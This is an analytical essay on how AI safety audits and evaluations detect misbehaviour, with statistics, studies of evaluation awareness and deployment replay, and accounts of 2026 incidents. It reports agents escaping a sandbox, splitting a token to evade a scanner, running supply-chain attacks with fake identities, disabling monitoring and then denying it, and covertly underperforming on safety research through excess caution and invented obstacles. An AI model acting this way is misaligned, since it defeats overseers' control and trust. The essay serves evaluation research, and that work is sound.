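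If these had been four independent and equally difficult trials, three successes would be consistent with a true detection rate between about 19% and 99%. A clean audit would then reduce a 5% prior probability of a flaw to 4.1% at the lowest detection rate and 0.03% at the highest. But the exercises were not equally difficult. The researchers worked extensively to make the flaw hard to discover in only one of them, and human investigators found that flaw with some of the current methods.

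In earlier work, an auditing agent working without people identified seven of ten behaviours that researchers had given a Claude model through its instructions. In one of the three cases it missed, the model quietly underperformed at research, which looked like ordinary weakness. In another study, an automated audit rated four misaligned models as worse than their normal counterparts, and a brief review by people found seriously deceptive behaviour in all four. The reviewers also found milder problems in the four normal models, caused by how the researchers had trained them. In a third study, a person and an agent together identified three malicious models and correctly cleared two harmless ones. This is useful evidence on false alarms, but two models are far too few to estimate a rate.

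Anthropic also argues that monitoring during use should have several chances to catch a model that attempts something harmful, because a model that wants to act exactly once cannot easily do so if each of its copies decides independently. Even at the best rate for acting once, a 1-in-*n* chance at each of *n* opportunities, there is about a 63% chance that the model acts either never or at least twice. This calculation is correct, but it does not show that a model which acts once will probably act again. At that rate, the chance of no attempt is about 37%, of exactly one about 37%, and of two or more about 26%, so only about 42% of models that act at all act more than once. Anthropic adds that a model probably could not tune its rate so precisely, but this helps the argument only if the model errs by acting too often.

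The company concludes with "moderate confidence" that Mythos Preview has no unknown tendencies that would raise the risk. It is less confident than it was for earlier models that this one would not attempt any of the harms in the report, because Mythos Preview is more capable, including at some covert tasks, and is known to take reckless shortcuts that could cause such harm by accident. This is a reasonable conclusion. The argument against the model having a coherent goal is much stronger than the argument against it having a narrow one, and the behaviour missed in the exercise is an example of the narrow kind.

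### Wrong goals or erratic errors?

All of this assumes that the failure to look for is a consistent one. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, ask whether capable models will instead fail erratically, in ways that serve no goal at all. They give a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

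Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose the telephone assistant should refund a customer $20, and the company replays the call many times with its old and new versions.

| Version | Average refund | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
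|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | $10 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| New | $18 | 4 | 16 | 20 | 80% |

The new version is more "incoherent" even though it is better on both counts and has a tenth of the total error, because the measure describes the kind of mistake a model makes, not how many.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, software repair and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This share was also larger in long attempts than in short attempts at the same question, though both were about as accurate, so the pattern is not due only to harder questions making models reason longer. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally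 or less consistent errors on the hardest questions, where the trend was noisy.

The researchers predict that future AI systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They conclude that research on reward hacking and misspecified goals becomes relatively more important. A model trained well on the wrong objective would still pursue it consistently, regardless of its other errors.

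Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts the study's measurements but rejects its conclusion. She objects that the study measures whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not with reality, and that the method needs a known right answer, which is often missing in real use. She worries most about what she calls epistemic drift, where a model stays consistent and passes its checks while its outputs gradually move away from the truth. That drift would show up as bias if the answer key were accurate and current, so her objection is strongest where the key is out of date or does not exist. Given what the researchers say about misspecified goals, though, she goes too far in reading the study as advice to prevent accidents instead of constraining wrong goals.

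*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar complaint. It argues that the study gives "incoherence" a technical meaning but draws conclusions that depend on the everyday one. By the technical definition, a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent. In replies, people who worked on the study agreed that the term was confusing and that their blog summary had overstated what the results mean for superintelligent systems, and they revised the summary. They defended the main argument, replying that if variance makes up most of a model's error, any wrong goal it pursues is unlikely to stay the same from one copy or moment to the next, unless training rewarded that goal directly.

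Two further posts question what the experiments can show. According to *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, the results also fit an explanation unrelated to the models under test. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that the single measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and fixes.

The finding about long reasoning is the most solid part of the study. The inference from that finding to dangerous goals is weak, because a wrong goal might affect only a few important decisions and hardly change a model's average error on exam questions. Mythos Preview's reckless shortcuts are hard to classify as either noise or the result of a wrong goal, because they recurred but Anthropic found no hidden goal behind them.

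Whether a bad result is consistent or erratic still matters to the auditor who found it. If the telephone assistant promises a false refund in 28 of 30 replays of a call, the engineers should suspect the reward or the training calls. If it does so in three of 30, running the call several times and taking the most common answer would remove most of the errors, and an auditor who tried the call only once would probably have seen nothing wrong. The AuditBench models were trained to show their behaviours consistently, so their detection rates are weak evidence of how often an audit would catch erratic behaviour.

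## Do test results predict behaviour in use?

An audit can show that a behaviour exists, but a release team also needs to know how often it will occur once customers are using the model. Developers usually estimate that rate from tests. The estimate can be far off even when the criterion is right and the scoring is accurate.

### How much a clean test rules out

Suppose the telephone company runs 54,000 test calls and the assistant never promises a false refund. The true rate of false refunds may still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent calls is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The company can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have made a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest rate it cannot rule out is given by

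(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 54,000 clean calls, the upper bound is 3/54,000, or 1 in 18,000. At that rate, a million real calls would include about 56 false refunds. The actual number may be much lower, but the test cannot show that it is. The company would need three million clean calls to lower the bound to one false refund per million calls.

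The rule holds only if the scorer recognises every failure. If it recognises only half of them, the bound doubles to 1 in 9,000. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), were more cautious when they searched about 700,000 real ChatGPT replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their audit would notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With these assumptions, a clean audit ruled out only behaviours more common than about 1 in 35,000, whereas the rule of three would have given about 1 in 233,000.

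The trials also have to be independent. If the 54,000 calls are 540 scripts repeated 100 times each, and the assistant either always or never fails on a given script, the company has in effect run 540 trials, and the bound is 1 in 180.

The bound applies only to calls like those in the test. Suppose the billing system was working during every test call but is down during one real call in 1,000, and the assistant promises a false refund in half of those calls. The real rate is then 1 in 2,000, or about 500 false promises in a million calls, which is nine times the calculated upper bound. Running more test calls with the system working would lower the bound without making it more accurate.

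The company could instead test 10,000 calls with the billing system down. If none led to a false refund, the false refund rate in such calls would be at most about 3 in 10,000. Only one real call in 1,000 happens with the billing system down, so these calls would add at most about 0.3 false refunds per million calls overall. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately skewing the sample in this way for very rare failures, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a random million. However, evaluators need to know which conditions to oversample and how common they are in use.

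### What a model says it would do

Evaluators can run thousands of trials cheaply by describing a situation and asking the model how it would act. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that the answers are poor evidence about agents. An agent here is a language model inside a "scaffold", software that feeds it information and carries out its commands. In one example, from the benchmark TrustLLM, the model is a babysitter and must choose between exposing a child to lethal danger and keeping it safe and entertained. Few models will get this wrong, even if they might act dangerously when given real tools.

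Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that anyone who infers an agent's safety from questionnaire answers assumes that the answers carry over to the model's behaviour inside a scaffold, and that this behaviour carries over from the tested situations to others. They concentrate on the first assumption and illustrate the problem with a model that is about to be replaced. Someone using a questionnaire would tell the model that its weights will be retired tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then ask whether it will. An agent inside the company would have to work out that it is being replaced from an email about the new version, which arrives among messages about lunch and a fire-safety policy, and nobody would point out that it could copy itself.

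A questionnaire usually offers a model a few options, while an agent can write code, send messages and take many steps, each of which affects what it sees next. The questionnaire also relies on the model being able and inclined to report accurately what it would do.

These differences make the inference doubtful, but they do not show how often it fails. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary and the question open. Psychologists check the construct validity of an extraversion questionnaire by looking at whether people who score highly also behave in an extraverted way. Evaluators could do the same by giving a group of models both the questionnaire and a matching agent task. Until a questionnaire has been checked this way, it is safer to read its scores as evidence of what a model knows about ethics rather than of how it will behave. The telephone company can avoid the problem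 by connecting its assistant to a dummy billing system and counting the false refunds.

### Single prompts and refusals

Tests that score a chatbot's actual replies can still differ from real use, because many stop after one message. Anthropic criticised such tests in *Building strong safety evaluations*, published in November 2026. In one of its examples, reported by Business Standard, a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation suggests a plan to target vulnerable people.

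Suppose a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful reply to each of the first three messages, 5% on the fourth and 10% on the fifth, provided its earlier replies were fine. A single-prompt test would report a failure rate of 1%. Over five messages, the chance of at least one harmful reply is

1 − 0.99³ × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 17%

Anthropic recommends having another AI model play the user, as it did when testing OpenAI's models, and failing the tested model if any of its replies is inappropriate. Longer conversations produce more failures under this rule, so evaluators should compare models at the same conversation length, preferably one that real users reach.

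Anthropic also objects to using refusal rates alone. A model that refuses every question about suicide would leave a person in crisis without support. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that the company wants evaluators to ask whether a reply makes harm more or less likely, and to measure over-refusal as well. The company also warns that scores can change when answer options are reordered or when open questions replace multiple-choice ones. This is another reason to distrust questionnaires, since real requests don't come with a set of answers to choose from.

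In its guidance on evaluations of users' wellbeing, Anthropic advises evaluators to match the way they access the model to the risk they are making claims about. For example, a result from the bare model may not hold for an app that adds its own instructions and filters.

### Recognising the test

Even a realistic task can mislead if the model recognises it as a test. Researchers call such recognition evaluation awareness. In a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) cited evaluation awareness as a reason to doubt how much the company's alignment assessment could detect. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

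Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each finished transcript came from real use or a test. One monitor searched the original model's reasoning for explicit statements that it was undergoing an alignment test. Another looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how a task is graded, rewarded or overseen, whether or not the task is a test.

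| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed real conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The results depend heavily on the measure. The copy often relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". Its answers show that GPT-5.2 could recognise a test when asked, but not that it had considered whether it was being tested while working. The real conversations it mistook for tests were mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

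*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that written reasoning, by contrast, gives only a lower bound on how often models recognise tests, because a model may recognise a test without writing so. Searching for keywords is cruder still. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) describes such a search over 1,680 agent runs, in which most matches were ordinary uses of words like "evaluator". The researchers could not search encrypted reasoning and did not know what share of the real cases they had found. Anthropic has acknowledged that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

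Researchers have to alter a model's awareness of being tested to find out whether that awareness changes its behaviour. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing its tendency to mention that it was being tested. The model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios that tempted it to do so, so the ordinary test had made it look safer than it was. A model could also "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, on a test of dangerous capabilities.

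Awareness of being tested may also make a model look worse. When Anthropic simulated a cybersecurity incident involving Claude Mythos 5, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They might have been more careful with a real system, but only if they could tell that it was real. Anthropic is cautious about applying the result outside the simulation.

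### Warnings in tests and in real work

An OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), compared how often six models made the right decision in a test with how often they did so in comparable real situations. The models were working as agents on long tasks and had run into a warning, restriction or obstacle.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six models did worse in a test of respecting warnings than in real cases from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Their success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test. In their reasoning, the models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

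The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain much of the gap. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. A model looking for planted instructions may mistake a genuine warning for one and ignore it.

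These figures alone could be misleading, since the test's purpose may be easier to guess in cases that are easier anyway. Hsu and Arnesen therefore tested this by varying what they told the models. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective raised the success rate substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered it. So a developer could improve a model's score by making the purpose of the test more obvious, without changing how the model treats real warnings.

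OpenAI later summarised the study as showing that models with high rates of metagaming respect warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. The results support a more specific explanation, that models guess the objective wrongly, because the gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong objective. Metagaming may still make such guesses more common. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that metagaming had increased during some of the reinforcement learning meant to improve capabilities in o3 and later models.

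The models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in use, so OpenAI considers the scores useful for comparing models. They are much less useful for setting a pass mark, because a model that fails the test may be acceptable in use. The scores could also rank a particular pair of models wrongly. For example, one model might score 60% in the test and another 45%. If the first does 11 points better in use and the second 37 points better, both within the range OpenAI found, their success rates in use are 71% and 82%.

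The sample of six models is small, and the test cases only roughly match real ones. Harder test cases may explain part of the gap. OpenAI has started tracking the gap, which should show whether it changes with new models.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's replays of past conversations avoid many of these signs of a test. Williams and colleagues call the method deployment simulation and use it to make forecasts that developers can check. Developers take a random sample of recent conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. They search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and count the known kinds. After release, they make the same measurements on real use and compare them with the forecast.

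The random sample also makes the rule of three more useful, because the trials resemble real use as long as people keep asking for similar things. But the method covers only one reply at a time, so it cannot show how a user and the new model would influence each other over several turns.

Williams and colleagues tested replay on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their final forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour after the release but before they looked at the results from real use. Across three releases, they examined the kinds of prohibited content whose real frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted whether the frequency would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, were right in seven of the 13.

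For GPT-5.4, replay predicted rates of misbehaviour no more accurately on average than simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It was more accurate for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed substantially, but a developer does not know beforehand which rates will change that much.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", where a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Such errors arose mainly because the replay software did not work exactly like the live product. With a perfect copy of the live environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold.

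Outsiders can use the method with public conversations. Williams and colleagues tried it with WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, and the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. WildChat worked fairly well for ordinary chat, but nobody has tested whether public data would work for agents.

Agents are harder to replay because they may use software tools hundreds of times in one task. The new model may try to open a file that the old one never opened, so the record contains no response to return. Letting the model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has a second language model simulate the tools' responses.

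Inconsistent simulated responses can reveal to an assistant that it is being tested. Suppose the telephone assistant looks up a customer's balance twice, a minute apart, and gets $40 and then $55, although nobody has paid or bought anything. The assistant may conclude that the billing system is fake. If it also guesses that the test is about reporting errors, it may report a discrepancy that it would have ignored on a real call. Its behaviour is then no longer a good guide to what it would do with a real customer, even though the conversation came from one.

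Williams and colleagues tried to reduce such inconsistencies in a study of about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. Besides the record of the original session and a copy of the code, they gave the simulating model a database of responses from other sessions and read-only access to network services. It could also run some commands on the code instead of inventing the results. To check the realism, they showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of each session and asked it to pick the real one. Without these aids, GPT-5.4 mistook the simulation for the real session 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

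GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge, so a stronger model might notice flaws it missed. OpenAI warns that an environment may seem realistic to one generation of models but obviously artificial to the next. Developers therefore have to repeat the realism check for each new model, preferably with a judge at least as capable as the model they are testing.

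## What did evaluations of the 2026 frontier models catch and miss?

In 2026, OpenAI published accounts of several failures in its newest models, including some that its tests had missed. Readers can combine these accounts with outside testers' results to work out which layer of evaluation found each flaw and whether anyone had been looking for it.

### Failures that took longer than the tests

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim in geometry. Engineers had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when employees began using the model in a limited, monitored trial, they saw failures that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI then paused access.

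In one case, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack. The contest's instructions were to post results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. Its sandbox, a restricted environment, should have kept it off outside sites, but the model spent an hour finding a vulnerability and then posted its results publicly. Earlier models had given up on that step.

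In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, which works like a password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never processed the whole token. The model wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

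OpenAI could tell that both acts were wrong without a new rule, but its tests were designed for models that work for shorter periods. Suppose a model that keeps trying has a 1% chance per minute of finding a way out of its sandbox. A ten-minute test would catch an escape about 10% of the time, an hour-long test about 45% and an eight-hour test about 99%. Test length makes no difference if a model stops at the first obstacle, so short tests may have been enough for earlier models.

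The disguised token also showed the weakness of judging one action at a time, as many of OpenAI's controls did. Splitting or joining a string is harmless by itself, but a monitor that read the whole session could easily have caught the evasion because the model explained what it was doing.

OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and built a monitor that reviews whole sessions and can pause them until the user decides whether to continue. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and trained the model to remember them better. Some of the failures may therefore have come from forgotten instructions rather than a wrong objective, but forgetting does not explain why the model disguised a token.

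To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. The comparison is rough because the model may not repeat the same action in a replay. The low severity was partly luck. In one case, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on its machine, but the command timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

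### Astra's results on OpenAI's own tests

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI then built more tests of whether a model stays within its task, and added alignment evaluations that could block employees from using a new model. When it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card gives these results, all from tests without the safeguards of the released product:

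| Situation | What counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| An automatic reviewer refuses a command | Trying to get round the refusal | 5% | 0% |
| The model meets a warning or an access restriction | Looking for another way to do the task | 64% | 19% |
| A hard hacking task has a forbidden shortcut | Mounting a substantial attack on the shortcut | 55.4% | 0% |
| A message board urges the model to act improperly | Following the instructions | 52% | 0% |
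| Office work with confusing permissions | Any unintended harmful outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% |

OpenAI tested Astra with a honeypot, a target that evaluators plant to see whether a model will attack it. OpenAI took the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and hid a second copy of the answer in nearby infrastructure that Astra had no permission to touch. Astra did not take this shortcut, and it solved 1.3% of the problems legitimately.

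OpenAI built the tests with the reviewer and the warnings after Astra had finished training. It designed the honeypot after the Hugging Face attack and says it did not create training tasks to match it, although its training penalised cheating elsewhere. The improvement is therefore better evidence of general good behaviour than a high score would be on tests that engineers had trained the model for.

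Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, was less impressed. Transformer quotes him as saying that a drop in specific bad behaviours from a high rate to about zero suggests OpenAI is covering up particular problems without fixing the underlying drives. If he is right, Astra should behave much worse when it faces a temptation OpenAI's engineers did not anticipate.

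### From 73 severe flags to 34

OpenAI also used its replay method to simulate both models' work on 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. An automated monitor rated the results from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. Sol received 73 flags at level 3 (0.135% of tasks) and Astra received 34 (0.063%). Neither received any at level 4.

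Chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large. If the flags are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true reduction runs from about 30% to 69%. The reduction was slightly larger, at 57%, when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model mentioned that it might be in a test. Although flags fell overall, the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials. In one severe case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it found a running service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages.

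The monitor is a bigger source of doubt because OpenAI judged misalignment from the models' written reasoning, and it reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Astra also has more control over its written reasoning. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that when one set of tests told the models to change what they wrote in their reasoning, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and Sol only 16.1%.

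If the monitor's detection rate for severe cases was less than 47% as high for Astra as for Sol (34 divided by 73), Astra actually had more of them. A gap that wide seems unlikely for highly destructive acts, which OpenAI says a monitor can often recognise from the actions alone. It is more plausible for subtler faults, such as deliberately poor work, which can look like an honest mistake.

### Attacks outside the task

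Agents also exceeded their permissions in an exercise by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to OpenAI, the agents had live internet access but were allowed to attack only certain simulated networks. AISI identified 19 incidents, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol.

For Astra, AISI wrote a new test modelled on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source software. The model faces a hard hacking exercise that earlier attempts have failed to solve, and internet access seems to be on by accident. AISI simulates all the model's tools, so the model cannot reach a real system. One way to cheat is a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in a component that other software relies on.

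*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block this kind of activity. Astra used fake identities to deceive simulated developers and posted comments from fake accounts disputing accurate security reviews.

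Help Net Security does not give the number of runs behind these percentages. OpenAI's system card, published almost four weeks before AISI's post, gives counts only for Astra. Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when the card came out, so the 29.2% probably comes from a later version of the test, and comparing Astra's 12% with Sol's 6.3% would be a mistake. Because the count is so small, 2 in 500 is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 0.05% and 1.4%.

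Unclear permission seems to explain much of the behaviour. Astra often asked before attacking, which neither older model ever did. The automated reply was to use its best judgement, which Astra sometimes took as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

OpenAI's honeypot and AISI's simulation both gave Astra a hard hacking task and an unauthorised way to get ahead. Astra never attacked the targets OpenAI had planted, but it often attacked the ones in AISI's simulation. This contrast supports Greenblatt's worry, but it does not prove that OpenAI had fixed only one form of the problem, because the tests differed in several ways, including how clearly they marked what was off limits.

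### How can both results be true?

OpenAI's coding tasks sample ordinary work, where attacking a stranger's software seldom helps. UK AISI built a scenario where such an attack is useful and the rules are vague. Astra could easily have improved in ordinary work and become worse in AISI's scenario. AISI also counted completed attacks, so a more skilful model would score higher even if it were no more inclined to try. But skill is probably not the whole explanation, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than earlier OpenAI models.

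Which model causes more trouble overall depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose a share *f* of a company's tasks resemble AISI's and the rest resemble OpenAI's coding tasks. The two models have equal rates of serious failure when

*f* × (0.292 − 0.063) = (1 − *f*) × (0.00135 − 0.00063)

This gives *f* ≈ 0.003, or about one task in 320. If tasks like AISI's are rarer than that, Astra fails less often than Sol. This calculation weights all failures equally, but malicious code in a popular component could harm thousands of people who never used the model. However, the classifiers that AISI switched off should block many such attacks in the released product.

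Both results also come from simulations, and Astra may act differently when it detects one. Apollo Research gave the strongest warning about this, concluding that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. It had only three days to test a nearly final version, and Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one level of reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest. In one test, a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. With 10,000 runs, the estimate of 0.17% is quite precise, but more runs would not show whether Astra acts the same way when it doesn't detect a test.

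OpenAI's claim of better alignment is most convincing as a comparison with Sol on the kind of coding its employees do, and much less so as a general description of Astra. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a similar caution to the system card, saying that finding no failures in its tests did not establish reliability in other settings.

### The flaw that employees noticed

AISI had also tested whether Astra would sabotage AI safety research and found no cases. But OpenAI researchers had noticed behaviour resembling sabotage by 20 August, two weeks before the release, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. On safety projects, Astra added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. One researcher using it to evaluate sabotage by models made no progress for days, then advanced quickly after switching to another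 model.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes OpenAI's November report on the problem. In most of the sessions where Astra underperformed, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to do so, and the company's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. The simulation of 54,218 coding tasks relied on a similar kind of monitor, so it could have missed the problem too.

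OpenAI then tested for this by taking coding tasks and changing only the names, comments and documentation, so that each task appeared once as safety research and once as research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden scoring items in the safety version and 16% in the capability version. Sol's results were almost the same in both.

OpenAI says the simplest explanation is excessive caution. When it removed every run in which Astra's reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt, the gap shrank from six percentage points to 0.75. Telling Astra to be careful made the gap 50% larger. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was trying to hide its abilities or strategically obstruct safety research, but could not rule out motives that never appeared in the reasoning.

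The specified objective may be part of the cause. The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning. OpenAI checked one of the automatic graders from that training by having it score an example of the bad behaviour. In that test, the grader rated quietly reduced help above both an open refusal and full completion. OpenAI also found that the gap disappeared when it subtracted the effect of one fine-tuning dataset from the finished model. It has not confirmed that either the grader or the dataset was responsible.

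This kind of fault can weaken later evaluations, because researchers use Astra to help build and run them. In one case OpenAI reported, Astra removed some samples from a safety evaluation without clearly telling the user why. As with the GPT-4o update, some employees had noticed a problem before the release, but the company had no test that measured it.

### Why did OpenAI cancel GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) summarises the two faults the Journal reported. The model was not always honest about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

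Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that a different model caused the 20 September incident in which an agent got round network restrictions during training. The reported reason for the cancellation was therefore the internal test results, not that incident.

Neither Pearl nor Mint names the tests, but OpenAI already had criteria for both faults. Its GPT-5.6 system card reported that those models went beyond the user's intentions more often than GPT-5.5 did. The GPT-6 Astra card, published 25 days before the news of the cancellation, included tests for false reports about coding work and for unauthorised actions. OpenAI based some of these tests, including the honeypot, on the summer's failures, but it had already been measuring whether models overstepped their instructions.

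OpenAI released GPT-5.6 despite its greater tendency to overstep, but cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over a similar fault after a summer of public incidents. The consequences of a bad evaluation result had probably changed more than the criteria, though Astra's regression may also have been larger.

The cause is less clear. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "laziness", meaning it was less likely to stop before finishing a difficult task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that there was a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness. This suggests that the reward placed too much weight on finishing tasks.

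Such a reward can be wrong even if it includes a penalty for overstepping. Suppose the telephone assistant needs a supervisor's approval before it credits a customer's account. It earns one point for each solved call and loses half a point whenever a checker catches it issuing a credit without approval. It solves 95% of calls if it acts alone, but only 70% if it asks first, because some callers hang up while they wait. If the checker catches 30% of unapproved credits, the average rewards are:

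- acting alone: 0.95 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.80
- asking first: 0.70

The assistant would therefore learn not to ask. If the checker caught 80% of unapproved credits, acting alone would earn only 0.55, and the assistant would learn to ask. Engineers who read the reward formula would see the same penalty in both cases.

Another possible explanation is that the training reward scored unauthorised actions correctly, but the model persisted too far when it met new kinds of task in the tests. OpenAI could distinguish the two explanations by scoring the failed test runs with the training reward. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company planned to investigate the root cause, keep the same base model and use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. OpenAI therefore seems to have expected the fault to lie in the later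 stages of training, but it made this plan before identifying a cause.

Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra did not remove these faults from models already in use. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* reports that on 6 October, a GPT-6 Astra agent migrating a program inside OpenAI removed the company's monitoring system and then falsely told the user that it had not. One incident does not give a failure rate, but this one involved an unauthorised action and a false report, the same two faults that led to GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation.

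### What changed with GPT-6.2?

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. The alignment tests for GPT-6.2 included checks for destructive actions and for violations of the Model Spec.

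The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, but it omitted known obstacles more often. Dishonesty about its work was one of the faults that had stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, so getting worse on a related measure evidently did not automatically block a release. OpenAI may have considered this regression smaller, or thought good results elsewhere made up for it.

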